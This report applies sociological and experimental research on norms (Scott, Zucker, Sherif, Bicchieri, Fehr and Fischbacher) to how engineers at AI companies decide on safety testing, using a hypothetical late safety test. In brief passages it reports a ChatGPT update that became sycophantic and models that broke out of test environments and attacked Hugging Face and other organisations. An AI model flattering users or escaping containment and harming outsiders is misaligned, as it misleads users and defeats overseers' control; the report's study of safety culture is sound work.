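# How safety norms shape engineers' behaviour inside AI development organisations

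## What a safety norm is, and two accounts of how it works

A safety norm is a standard of careful conduct, written or unwritten, that members of a group share and expect of one another. At an AI company, one norm might be that nobody cuts a safety test short to meet a launch date, and another that anyone who sees a strange test result tells someone. Sociologists still disagree about why people follow norms, but two explanations stand out for engineers. One is that a well-established norm keeps the unsafe option from coming to mind at all. The other is that engineers do think of the unsafe option but decide against it because they expect colleagues to notice and disapprove. A company that wants careful engineers would do different things depending on which explanation it believed.

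### The people and their decisions

The engineers in this report train, test and release AI models at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Testing includes evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure what a model can do and how it behaves, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The work involves small choices, such as how long a test should run, whether a team may skip a check because last month's version of the model passed it, and whether one odd line in a log is worth a message to another team late on a Friday.

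By late 2026 much depended on such choices. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought training should stop.

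Companies have written rules for the largest decisions. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks and on what it will do if they cross set thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards because its framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Most daily choices are far smaller, and no framework mentions them. Even the rules for release are unfinished. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers, standards bodies and regulators still have to work out protocols for deciding whether, how and on what conditions to release a model.

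An episode at OpenAI in 2025 illustrates this gap. The company updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and telling them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI later recounted that, before the launch, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the evaluations looked good, users in trials liked the new version, and the company had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy. It launched the update and afterwards called this the wrong decision. No rule specified how strongly a tester should press a vague concern, or how much weight a manager should give it.

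In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reported a more serious case. Two employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. Models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI startup Hugging Face and other organisations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company took all such concerns seriously. That same month, some months after executives had overridden the two employees' warning, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns that its researchers had raised.

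### Norms, rules, habits and convictions

Not every regular behaviour among engineers is a norm. Elster (1989), in *Social Norms and Economic Theory*, distinguishes legal norms from social norms by who enforces them. Specialists enforce the law because they would otherwise lose their jobs, while ordinary members of the community enforce social norms, and not always out of self-interest. The same distinction applies inside a company. A safety check is a written rule if a security officer can discipline an engineer for skipping it, and a norm if other engineers would disapprove. Often it is both, though a company can also have a rule that everyone ignores or a norm that nobody wrote down.

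A habit is private, so an engineer who always starts long tests in the evening can switch to mornings without owing anyone an explanation. Elster notes that breaking a habit brings no guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of tooth-brushing, which nearly everyone does each morning, but not because others do. Counting how often engineers wait for test results therefore cannot establish that they have a norm of waiting. A norm can also exist where hardly anyone visibly follows it. The encyclopedia cites a 1972 study of the Ik, a starving people whose hunters went out alone so that no one could expect them to share the catch. The hunters plainly recognised the norm of sharing and were avoiding situations where it would apply. A researcher who avoids opening a log so as never to have to report its contents would be avoiding a norm in much the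 same way.

A private conviction is a person's own belief that an act is wrong, and it guides their conduct whatever others do or expect. Elster's nearest category is the private norm, a rule that people impose on themselves to overcome weakness of will and keep to because breaking it would make them feel guilty, whether or not anyone else approves. The two match only loosely, because a conviction about safety concerns harm to others more than self-discipline, but neither depends on other people's opinions.

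Norms involve accountability, which habits and convictions lack. The Stanford encyclopedia sets out a definition by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013), on which a principle is a norm within a group if a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know that the others do. Members can then praise or blame one another for following or breaking it. Suppose five engineers each think that tests must run to the end, but none knows what the others think. On this definition, their conviction is not a norm.

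### Scott's three elements

The sociologist W. Richard Scott devised a widely used scheme for sorting explanations of why people comply. In *My Own Book Review*, Scott recalls reading the work on institutions in anthropology, economics, political science and sociology. Nearly all the differences, by Scott's account, concerned whether people follow rules because they are rewarded for it, because they believe they are morally obliged to, or because they are doing what they think reasonable others would do. Scott called these the regulative, normative and cultural-cognitive elements, and treated them as three "pillars" of any institution, meaning a durable arrangement of rules, norms and shared beliefs that gives social life its order. The table below follows the comparison in the first edition of Scott's book (1995), as reproduced in TheorizeIt's *Institutional theory*.

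| | Regulative | Normative | Cultural-cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of compliance | Expedience | Social obligation | Taken for granted |
| Mechanism | Coercive | Normative | Mimetic |
| Logic | Instrumentality | Appropriateness | Orthodoxy |
| Source of legitimacy | Legally sanctioned | Morally governed | Culturally supported, conceptually correct |

The basis of compliance is whatever makes a person comply. An engineer may run a required test because skipping it would leave her worse off (expedience), because she owes it to the people who rely on her (social obligation), or because she sees it as part of releasing a model and never considers skipping it (taken for granted).

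The mechanism is how the pressure reaches people. Coercive pressure comes from rules with penalties attached. Normative pressure comes from the expectations that go with a role or profession. Mimetic pressure comes from imitation, as when a new recruit watches how the team handles a release and does the same.

In this table, "logic" means the reasoning a person would give if pressed. Under instrumentality, they consider what they stand to gain or lose. Under appropriateness, they consider what someone in their position should do. Under orthodoxy, they give little reasoning and mostly just state that this is how releases are done.

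A practice's source of legitimacy is what makes it seem right to the people who follow it. Law or official rules may back the practice, it may match shared moral standards, or it may fit everyone's picture of the work so well that it simply makes sense.

*Overcoming institutionalised barriers to digital health systems*, a case study of a health technology, summarises the columns as what must happen, what should happen and what generally happens. The last phrase is a little weak for Scott's purpose, and the study's description of the cultural-cognitive pillar as "rendering alternatives inconceivable or unsound" is more precise. Later versions of the table also attach feelings to each column. In the adaptation printed in *A scoping review of the uses and institutionalisation of knowledge*, fear and guilt belong to the regulative element, shame and honour to the normative, and certainty and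 confusion to the cultural-cognitive. Confusion is a useful clue that a practice is taken for granted, because a colleague who breaks such a practice baffles people before she offends them.

Some reviewers thought Scott was asking readers to choose one pillar. Scott replied that the elements are analytic tools, that they usually occur together, especially in robust institutions, and that the mix can change, so that obligation and shared assumptions may later sustain an arrangement that began with rules and penalties. Meyer and Rowan had already allowed for this in 1977, writing that institutional rules may be taken for granted or may be supported by public opinion or the force of law. A testing requirement that management imposes could, after enough releases, become something no one thinks to question, so which explanation is right may depend on how old the norm is.

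### The cognitive account and the policing account

On the cognitive account, which draws on Scott's third column, safety norms work mainly by keeping unsafe options out of consideration. In Fredrik Björck's description, quoted by TheorizeIt, people learn a pattern of behaviour and act it out, and others learn it from them, until it is so ingrained that those who follow it have trouble noticing that anything is steering them. On this view, engineers follow the norm without effort, even when nobody is watching. The account's defenders then rely on laboratory experiments about what people come to take for granted. In writing about AI, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) comes close to the cognitive account when it argues that culture conditions which safety actions are "available, intelligible, and legitimate", although "legitimate" also covers moral approval.

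This account does not fit AI companies easily. Practices need time to settle, and *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes the leading laboratories as adolescent institutions, none much more than a decade old. The staff whom Mills interviewed were arguing openly about whether to release models at all, so on that question, at least, people still consider every option. The account is more likely to fit smaller routines, such as recording test results or having a second person review code, which engineers may have absorbed long before they joined an AI company.

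The policing account says that safety norms work mainly through colleagues' approval, disapproval, questions and exclusion. An engineer thinks of a shortcut but expects someone to ask about it in a meeting, or to trust her less afterwards. That expectation is enough to deter her, even if nobody ever says anything. Cristina Bicchieri's theory, which bases norms on people's beliefs about what others do and expect of them, is the most careful version of this idea. The policing account readily explains why an engineer with no strong views on safety might behave carefully in one team and carelessly in another.

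Fear of disapproval can deter an engineer from taking a shortcut only if colleagues can see the shortcut, or the engineer thinks they can. The Stanford encyclopedia points out that people often follow norms in complete anonymity, and fear of disapproval cannot explain that. Colleagues may also leave it to one another to object, because whoever speaks up risks an argument or a reputation for being difficult.

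The cognitive account matches Scott's cultural-cognitive column well, but the policing account matches only part of his normative column. Scott's table bases normative compliance on "social obligation", while *My Own Book Review* speaks of people who believe that they are morally obliged, which a person can believe even when no colleagues are present. The normative element therefore covers duties that people have made their own as well as the expectations of those around them, and the policing account claims only the expectations. In *Social Norms*, Etzioni asks the underlying general question of whether norms act on people only as external factors or also shape what they are disposed to want.

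If norms do shape people in that way, the result is private conviction, one of two rival explanations that any test of the main accounts has to rule out. An engineer may wait for a test because she thinks it wrong to release a model without it, and she would wait even if no one else at her company did. The encyclopedia gives some reason to doubt that personal beliefs guide conduct so reliably. In work on racial discrimination, Warner and DeFleur (1969) reported that people's behaviour depended mainly on what they believed society expected rather than on what they personally thought right. But that is evidence about a different kind of conduct, and researchers who went into AI safety because the risks worried them may act on their convictions more than most people do.

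Formal sanctions are the other rival explanation, and they belong to Scott's regulative pillar. Dismissal, a lost bonus or a lawsuit can produce careful behaviour without any norm. Formal sanctions differ from social policing in who acts and with what authority. A manager applies a formal sanction by filing a disciplinary report but not by frowning across the table, though an engineer worried about promotion might confuse the two.

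### The late safety test

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Tuesday, but a safety test that checks whether the model tries to get around the limits placed on it will not finish until Thursday. The company's framework requires this kind of test before release but does not specify how large the test must be or how much of it must be complete. The engineer in charge could wait until Thursday, release on Tuesday based on partial results that so far look clean, or run a smaller test that finishes on Monday night. The smaller test may be the most tempting option, because she could then truthfully report that the company had tested the model. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* describes the pressure she faces from competition among a handful of laboratories, which encourages them to treat safety work as friction. Evaluations that might delay a release are an obvious example.

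She waits.

On the cognitive account, she never considered the other two options. To her, an unfinished test meant the model was not ready, so she moved the date, much as she would have if the model had failed to load. If someone asked why she had not used the partial results, she might not understand the question at first.

On the policing account, she did weigh them. She imagined a colleague at the release meeting asking how many of the test cases had run, and the silence after her answer, and decided she would rather spend the two days.

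If formal sanctions explain the same choice, she makes it because of what the company could do to her, and her colleagues' opinion need not influence her. Perhaps a manager must approve the release, and engineers who misjudged what the framework requires have lost their jobs.

On the private conviction account, she waited because she believes that releasing a half-tested model puts strangers at risk and that this is wrong. She would have waited even if the whole team had urged her to release it and no one outside the team could ever have found out.

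The four explanations can also combine, or one can replace another over an engineer's career. An engineer who waited for a test the first time because she dreaded the meeting may, ten releases later, wait without thinking about it. If a company's records showed that every engineer had waited for every test, all four explanations would fit them equally well. The sociologists Schneiberg and Clemens identify a general form of this problem, which is that it can be hard to tell from the evidence whether institutions constrain people's choices or shape the people choosing.

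## How an unsafe option drops out of consideration

If the engineer with the late test never thought of releasing on Tuesday, something had already excluded that option from her thinking. In the 1960s the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann described how shared habits come to look like plain facts. The sociologist Lynne Zucker reported a laboratory test of part of their idea in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977). None of them was writing about safety, so applying their work to engineers is an extrapolation.

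### From repeated solution to plain fact

Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, break Berger and Luckmann's process into steps. In the first, habitualisation, people find a way of dealing with a recurring problem and reuse it until the situation itself prompts the response, with very little deciding. For example, a small team's first safety test might run late, and the team argues for an afternoon before deciding to wait. With the next model the argument takes ten minutes, and by the fourth someone has put two spare days into the schedule and nobody argues.

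So far the habit belongs to those particular people. In the next step, objectification, its meaning no longer depends on who is acting. "We waited last time" becomes "a release lead waits for the test". A second team can then copy what a release lead does without knowing anyone on the first team.

The founders remember the argument, so they know that the team could have decided otherwise. Engineers who join a year later have no such memory, and Tolbert and Zucker write that newcomers like these are apt to treat the practice as one of the "social givens". They call this step sedimentation. Berger and Luckmann described such a practice as "a reality that confronts the individual as an external and coercive fact". It is coercive in that it constrains people without threatening them.

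Once a safety norm is established, engineers may no longer think of the alternatives. Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, observed that organisations pass over more efficient ways of working, often because these are "literally not perceived". Zucker treats this as a drawback of stability, but it is useful for safety because engineers will not take the quicker route of releasing on partial results if it does not occur to them.

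Zucker argued that sanctions tend to undermine a practice's standing as a fact, because punishing people for departing from it implies that departing has its attractions. Explicit work rules, a long history, and ties to other practices that would have to change with it all strengthen that standing. For example, a college that wants to replace grades with written comments first needs graduate schools to accept the comments. A safety test would gain similar protection if the security review and customers' contracts both used its final results, because an engineer who skipped it would leave both incomplete.

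Most practices never reach full sedimentation, which requires near-complete spread and survival across generations of members. According to Tolbert and Zucker, an arrangement that only a few organisations have may last no longer than the person in charge of it. Others spread widely but still go out of fashion, and Tolbert and Zucker place quality circles and team-based production at this stage. Sedimentation can also stall if opponents organise or if nobody can demonstrate results. Safety testing is vulnerable to the second problem, because a prevented accident leaves no evidence that the test worked.

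### The moving light

A fixed point of light in a dark room appears to move. People have nothing to judge the distance by, so they rely heavily on what others report. Psychologists have used this illusion, the autokinetic effect, to produce small norms in the laboratory since the 1930s. In early work by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, recounted in an introductory psychology text by Dewey, people who had seen the light move 2 or 6 inches shifted their estimates towards about 4 inches in a group. Most kept to the group's figure when Sherif later tested them alone, and most denied that the others had influenced them.

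Sherif's 1937 paper *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* reports on a woman who raised her estimates and settled on a new standard, but who was uneasy and whispered, "Get me out of here." When asked weeks later to take part again, she refused to go down to that room. She adopted the group's standard much as the others did, but she seems to have felt pressure that they did not.

Zucker tested whether a standard lasts longer when it seems to come from an organisation. The light was the same in all three conditions, and only the experimenter's description of the situation changed. In the weakest condition, one participant heard another's personal estimate. In the middle condition, the instructions presented the participants as members of an organisation. In the strongest, the person giving the estimate also held the office of light operator in that organisation. An office-holder's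 estimate seems less like a personal opinion, which others need not share, and more like what anyone in the job would report.

Zucker ran three experiments, each testing one way a standard can persist: transmission (whether participants passed the estimate on to the next person), maintenance (whether they kept to it over time) and resistance to change (whether they held to it when someone new gave a different estimate). Tolbert and Zucker's summary reports that all three were high when institutionalisation was high. A title and a description of the setting were enough to make an arbitrary estimate more durable.

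Zucker's experiments do not establish why participants gave the estimates they did. She recorded the estimates but not what participants had considered, so a participant who thought of a smaller number and kept it to herself would look the same as one who never thought of it. Ten years later, Zucker listed competing interpretations of such results. Participants might suppose that an office-holder knows more than they do, which would make their deference sensible, or they might fear sanctions. Maintenance might also reflect the power of organisations. A later chapter by Zucker and Schilke, *Towards a theory of micro-institutional processes*, gives important roles to legitimacy, trust and social influence as well as routines, and two of these involve other people's standing or opinions.

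Participants also lost nothing by repeating the standard, whereas an engineer who waits for a late test loses two days and possibly a launch date. Nor could participants see the correct answer by looking at the light. When the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines, which they could see perfectly well, group pressure affected only about 37 per cent of their judgments. Partial test results on an AI model are probably less clear than the lines but clearer than the light. Experiments that could narrow this down are scarce, and Bitektine, Lucas and Schilke, in *Institutions under a microscope*, still call experimental designs unconventional in this branch of research.

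### Standards that faded

Other researchers had used the same light to test whether a standard lasts as a group's members are replaced, and their results are less encouraging. In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell planted collaborators in groups to report that the light moved 15 to 16 inches, whereas people left to themselves settled on about 4. They then replaced the collaborators one by one with ordinary participants, and the estimates fell sharply back towards 4 inches. The number of collaborators at the start made little difference.

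The year before Zucker's paper appeared, MacNeil and Sherif asked whether such a standard had been too far-fetched, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*. Their groups consisted of four male high school students who did not know one another. Each member called out 30 estimates per round, and after every round a newcomer replaced one member. Groups without collaborators settled on a range of 2 to 8 inches. In the other groups, three of the first four members were collaborators, who reported 9 to 15 inches in a milder condition and 15 to 21 inches in an extreme one. The table gives the share of all estimates that stayed within the collaborators' range after the last collaborator had left.

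| Round without collaborators | Planted range of 9 to 15 inches | Planted range of 15 to 21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% |
| 2 | 83% | 28% |
| 3 | 74% | 18% |
| 4 | 72% | 5% |
| 6 | 37% | 1% |
| 8 | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, then by the fourth round nobody left in the group had ever sat with a collaborator. In the milder condition, nearly three-quarters of estimates were still in the planted range, much as if newcomers had been given a fact. In the extreme condition, the standard had almost disappeared. There were only two groups in each condition, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the conditions is large.

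MacNeil and Sherif also describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971) that replaced the light with a game. Three players, who were not allowed to communicate, each named a number from 0 to 10, and the numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work, and the experimenters taught each group one of them. Groups that were taught a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it for all eleven generations, although others were just as easy.

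These results are compatible with Zucker's because Zucker varied who seemed to stand behind the standard, while MacNeil and Sherif varied how far it was from what people would have arrived at on their own. In their experiment, only fellow students stood behind the standard. An organisation's authority may slow the decay, but nobody in these studies tested whether an office-holder could sustain a standard as far-fetched as 15 to 21 inches for eight rounds.

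MacNeil and Sherif call a standard arbitrary to the extent that it differs from what current conditions would produce without it, so a well-founded standard can be arbitrary. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Experienced soldiers taught the custom to conscripts with some success at first, but after about a year of war few people used it. MacNeil and Sherif attribute this partly to the influx of nonprofessional soldiers and to the better chances of becoming an officer. Under a launch deadline, waiting for a complete test may be just as far from what a new hire would do unprompted, however good the reason for it. In a company that is hiring fast, new hires soon outnumber the experienced staff who might teach them to wait.

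There are two reasons to expect safety norms to hold up better than estimates of how far a light moved. MacNeil and Sherif caution that their task meant little to the participants, while attitudes that involve people deeply, such as religious or political ones, can last for generations even when they no longer suit conditions. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, passed two alternative solutions to a task down chains of people and found that the solutions changed more slowly when participants expected payoffs to be hard to predict. The payoff from a safety test is also hard to predict, but that would preserve careless routines as well as careful ones.

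### Three meanings of "unthinkable"

People call an option, such as an unsafe release, unthinkable in at least three situations. It may never occur to the engineer. It may occur to her, but she drops it at once without comparing dates or risks. Or she may think about it, perhaps at length, but not mention it because of how others in the room would react.

An engineer may never think of an unsafe option, dismiss it at once, or have it in mind but feel unable to say it. The cognitive account covers only the first two cases, because in neither does she weigh the option. The third is social policing, because her colleagues keep her from voicing the option. An observer can't tell the three cases apart by listening, since in each one nobody proposes the option.

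The best evidence for instant dismissal comes from research on how people judge what is possible. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked people whether various ordinary, immoral, irrational and physically impossible events were possible. Participants who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral events impossible than those who had time to reflect. People's quick sense of what can happen seems to leave out immoral acts, even when the question has just described them, and reflection restores them.

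If that carries over to engineers, one in a hurry should be less likely to think of a wrongful shortcut than one with an afternoon to spare. But this applies only to shortcuts she already considers wrong, and a smaller test on Monday night may look like ordinary efficiency. The participants also judged written descriptions of acts they had nothing to gain from, whereas an engineer with a launch date has a reason to look for shortcuts.

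The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs is about how people judge others for considering an option, though it is often cited in discussions of how options drop out of consideration. A taboo trade-off sets a value that people hold sacred, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues had participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for an operation to save a child or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time than if he decided quickly, even when he chose to save the child. When he had to choose between the lives of two children, long deliberation improved their opinion of him.

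Observers in the study condemned the man for having considered the option, which gives anyone who considers such an option good reason to hide it. The study is therefore evidence about options people can't openly discuss and the people who condemn others for considering them, but it does not establish that such options occur to no one. Silence about an option and failure to think of it may still reinforce each other. If founders keep quiet about a shortcut because colleagues would be appalled, the people they hire may never hear of it, and so may never think of it.

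### The consideration model

The two ways of preventing an unsafe choice, keeping it from coming up and keeping people from making it, fit into one line:

P(unsafe choice) = P(option considered) × P(chosen if considered)

The probability that an engineer chooses an unsafe option is the probability that they consider it multiplied by the probability that they choose it if they consider it. This assumes that nobody chooses an option without considering it. Considering an option means weighing it, so an option dismissed at once doesn't count as considered. On the cognitive account, a safety norm makes engineers less likely to consider the unsafe option. Social policing, private conviction and formal sanctions all make them less likely to choose it if they do consider it.

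In a hypothetical example, two companies sometimes release on partial results when a safety test runs late. At company A, release leads consider doing this in only 5 of every 100 late tests, but they go ahead in 40 per cent of the cases where they consider it, so the rate of unsafe release is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2 per cent. At company B, the leads consider it in 80 of every 100 late tests and go ahead in 2.5 per cent of those cases, which also gives 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.02. The two companies have the same rate of unsafe release for different reasons. Over twenty late tests, each has about a one in three chance of at least one unsafe release (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

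Suppose a sales director asks at every release meeting whether the partial results are good enough, so that everyone always considers the option. Company A's rate jumps from 2 per cent to 40 per cent, while Company B's rises to 2.5 per cent. Company A's earlier low rate depended on nobody asking that question.

Even without the sales director, group decisions put company A at more risk than the 5 per cent suggests, because only one person needs to raise the unsafe option. If five people attend the meeting and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of thinking of it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If that person always speaks up and the group then goes ahead 40 per cent of the time, the group will choose an unsafe release about 9 per cent of the time.

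The late test also gave leads more than one unsafe option, each with its own probability of being considered and of being chosen once considered. Everyone at company A may take for granted that a model needs a test before release. That rules out releasing with no test, and perhaps with half of one, but it does little to rule out the smaller test that finishes on Monday night, because it still counts as a test. If leads consider the smaller test half the time and choose it in 30 per cent of those cases, it adds 15 percentage points to the existing 2.

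The made-up numbers also hide a weakness in the model, which is that the two probabilities are unlikely to be independent. The engineers who think of the shortcut may be those under the most pressure to take it, and a talk that makes people more averse to a shortcut also makes them aware of it.

### Where the mechanism breaks

A taken-for-granted norm can exclude only options that people already know how to classify, because each step of Berger and Luckmann's process needs a problem that recurs in recognisable form. AI companies often face problems that do not. With the sycophantic ChatGPT update of 2025, OpenAI had no settled category for what its testers had sensed. Launching did not seem to be the unsafe option, because nothing marked it as different from any other launch.

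People rely most on one another's judgment when the evidence is ambiguous, as the moving light experiment illustrates, so a young industry may settle quickly on whatever the first teams happened to do. If those teams ran short tests, newcomers may assume that short tests are simply how testing is done.

A deadline can also bring an unsafe option back into consideration more directly. Once a manager has asked how much would be lost by waiting two days, releasing on Tuesday becomes an option with an estimated benefit. This does not contradict Phillips and Cushman, whose hurried participants responded on their own, with nobody arguing for the wrongful act. In companies, other people do argue for it. The OpenAI executives who answered a warning about monitoring by citing release dates had already made the trade-off explicit. Similarly, managers and engineers debated the danger to the space shuttle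 Challenger in a call on the eve of its launch in 1986, so launching was not unthinkable to anyone on the call.

Explicit discussion also brings an unsafe option into consideration, even without a deadline. People at Anthropic and OpenAI argue openly about whether to release their strongest models, so release is certain to be considered, and what the companies do depends entirely on what people choose after weighing it.

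Even a written rule can introduce the option that it forbids. New hires who read a rule that threatens a penalty for releasing on partial results learn that people are tempted to do so. Zucker's distinction between codifying a practice and punishing departures from it suggests different wording, such as a checklist with "final test results" as one of the entries. But the checklist doesn't explain why the team waits. Explaining that requires mentioning the alternative, but without an explanation, newcomers inherit a standard that their own circumstances give them no reason to keep. In MacNeil and Sherif's extreme condition, a standard like that had almost disappeared after four rounds.

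## How colleagues' expectations hold engineers to a norm

The policing account depends on what an engineer expects of her colleagues. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow only if they hold certain beliefs about others. If those beliefs change, a person may stop following the rule even if her values stay the same.

### The conditions for following a norm

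The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the conditions as Bicchieri stated them in 2006. A person must believe that a sufficiently large part of the group follows the norm in situations of this kind (an empirical expectation) and that a sufficiently large part of the group expects her to follow it (a normative expectation). In one version of the normative expectation, she also believes that these people prefer her to conform and may sanction her if she does not.

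For the engineer with the late safety test, the empirical expectation is her belief that other release leads at the company wait for their tests, which she may have formed by watching three launches slip. The normative expectation is her belief that her colleagues think she ought to wait. Possible sanctions for not waiting include a pointed question at the release meeting and the loss of an evaluator's trust in her reports. She can have one expectation without the other. She may know that everyone says tests should finish, but that half the leads release early. Or every lead may wait only because the release software takes two days anyway, in which case nobody would blame her for bypassing the delay.

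These beliefs need not be true. In cases of pluralistic ignorance, a whole team can keep up a practice that most members privately doubt. People also differ over what counts as a "sufficiently large" number of others. One lead might drop the norm after hearing of a single early release, while another would follow it until most leads had dropped it. According to the encyclopedia, groups usually tolerate more deviance from new norms than from entrenched ones, so companies whose testing routines are only a few years old may tolerate more departures from them.

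Bicchieri uses game theory to explain why engineers' expectations of each other matter so much. Suppose two release leads compete for launch dates. Without a norm, each does best by cutting her test short while the other waits for hers to finish, and worst by waiting while the other cuts hers short. Each does better by cutting her test short, whatever the other does, so both do it, although both would be better off if both waited. Where a norm exists and the leads care about it, each likes it best when both wait and second best when neither does, and waiting alone is still the worst outcome. Each then does best by doing what she expects the other to do, so both could end up waiting, or both could end up cutting their tests short.

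### When the risk of being noticed is enough

The sanctions part of this account fits into one line. An engineer complies when

p × s > g

Here p is the chance that colleagues notice the shortcut, s is the social penalty the engineer faces if they do, and g is what she gains by taking it. All three are her own estimates, because she has to decide before anyone reacts.

Releasing on Tuesday instead of waiting would save the engineer two days of work, so her gain, g, is 2. If colleagues found out, she would face awkward questions and lose some of their trust. She would give up five days of work to avoid that, so her loss, s, is 5. In a shared office, people stop at her desk to ask how the test is going, and she puts the chance that someone would notice at 60 per cent. Her expected loss from the shortcut is 0.6 × 5 = 3 days, which is more than the two days she would save, so she waits.

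A month later she is handling a similar release from home. Nobody else opens the log where the results go, so she puts the chance that someone notices at 10 per cent. The expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 days, and she releases on Tuesday. Her opinion of the shortcut hasn't improved, and her colleagues would be just as annoyed. She switches to the shortcut when the chance of being noticed falls below g/s, which here is 2/5, or 40 per cent.

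In the consideration model, this formula applies to the probability that an engineer chooses the unsafe option once she has considered it. It has no term for the empirical expectation, and it leaves out people who comply because they think their colleagues' expectations are legitimate.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports an experiment in which online participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light. The stated rule was to wait for green, but waiting cost them at least half their money. In one set of trials, breaking the rule also cancelled a one-dollar donation to charity. In some of these trials, the software took all of a rule-breaker's earnings with a probability of either 10 or 90 per cent. Someone who cared only about their own money would break the rule at 10 per cent and keep it at 90. In this set, 61 per cent of participants waited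 when there was no penalty, 62 per cent when the risk was 10 per cent, and 78 per cent when it was 90 per cent.

A weak threat did almost nothing and a strong one did a fair amount, as the formula predicts. But between 55 and 70 per cent of participants followed the rule and waited without any threat, even when they were alone and anonymous and their choice affected nobody else. Some of them were still responding to expectations. When Gächter and colleagues asked people what they would do at different levels of disapproval, 35 per cent said they would wait if hardly anyone disapproved of rule-breaking, and 56 per cent if nearly everyone did. About a fifth said they would wait whatever others thought, and nearly a third said they would never wait. Software imposed the penalty, though, and a colleague's disapproval may hurt more or less than losing a small sum of money.

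### What being watched does at work

Better evidence on colleagues comes from supermarkets. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2009) used detailed records of how fast cashiers at a large chain worked, and found that they sped up when a highly productive colleague joined the shift. The checkout layout let them test why, because some of a cashier's colleagues could see her and others could not. Her effort rose with the speed of the colleagues who faced her, but the speed of those she could see who did not face her made no difference.

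If cashiers had been copying the fast workers, they should have responded to the colleagues they could see. They did not, so social pressure explains the result more easily than imitation does. Cashiers also responded more to colleagues they often shared shifts with, whose opinions they would face again. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2009), the fast workers did not slow down in slower company, and the chain could have saved 123,529 hours of labour a year by optimally mixing fast and slow cashiers.

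Colleagues can easily see how fast a cashier works, but a careful safety test and a careless one can look alike to an engineer's colleagues. At an AI company, they may notice a missed launch date long before they notice a cursory evaluation. If engineers respond to being watched as the cashiers did, they will put their effort into what their colleagues can see, which may be meeting the launch date.

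### Whether colleagues impose a cost

The formula also works only if colleagues act on the shortcuts they notice. A badly tested model mostly endangers strangers, so the colleague who notices may have lost nothing herself. The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, tested whether people in that position punish. One player had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend them on punishing the first, who lost three points for each one she spent. The players were anonymous and played once, so she stood to gain nothing by punishing.

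At every gift below 50, roughly 60 per cent of the 22 third players punished the first player. First players who gave nothing lost 42 points on average, which left them with 58, more than the 50 they would have kept after an equal split. In another version, Fehr and Fischbacher compared third players with recipients who could punish for themselves. Recipients punished more than twice as hard for each point withheld, so giving less was profitable only when a third player did the punishing.

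If the release lead cuts short an evaluator's test, the evaluator is closer to the recipient's position than someone from another team at the meeting, and can be expected to object more strongly. Carpenter and Matthews note in *Norm Enforcement* that having only one outsider in the design may explain why outsiders' punishment was too weak. A release meeting has several outsiders. A meta-analysis by Shen, Cai and Wu (2025), *The effects of third-party intervention on prosocial behavior*, covering 10,289 participants, found that intervention by outsiders encouraged prosocial behaviour more when it was more probable (p in the formula) and when it was stronger (s).

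Some psychologists doubt that bystanders punish so readily outside the laboratory. Eric Pedersen argues in CU Boulder's *Humans might not be altruistic avengers after all, study finds* (2018) that researchers have "drastically overestimated" how readily third parties intervene on behalf of strangers, because they relied mostly on games in which participants can pay to punish. In field studies by Balafoutas and colleagues, only 4 to 17 per cent of observers punished litterers, and observers confronted them less often when they could punish them indirectly. Engineers know one another, which should make them readier to react, but their reaction may well be indirect. If a lead cuts a test short, her colleagues may start double-checking her numbers and stop asking her to join projects, without telling her why.

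### Barker's self-managing teams

James Barker's *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) describes what happens when colleagues take over control from managers. Barker studied a small circuit-board manufacturer, which he called ISE Communications, after it replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams in 1988. Management gave the teams a broad statement of the company's values and left them to work out how to act on it. The original members discussed it and agreed, for instance, that a team should deliver on time, and they stayed late when an order needed it.

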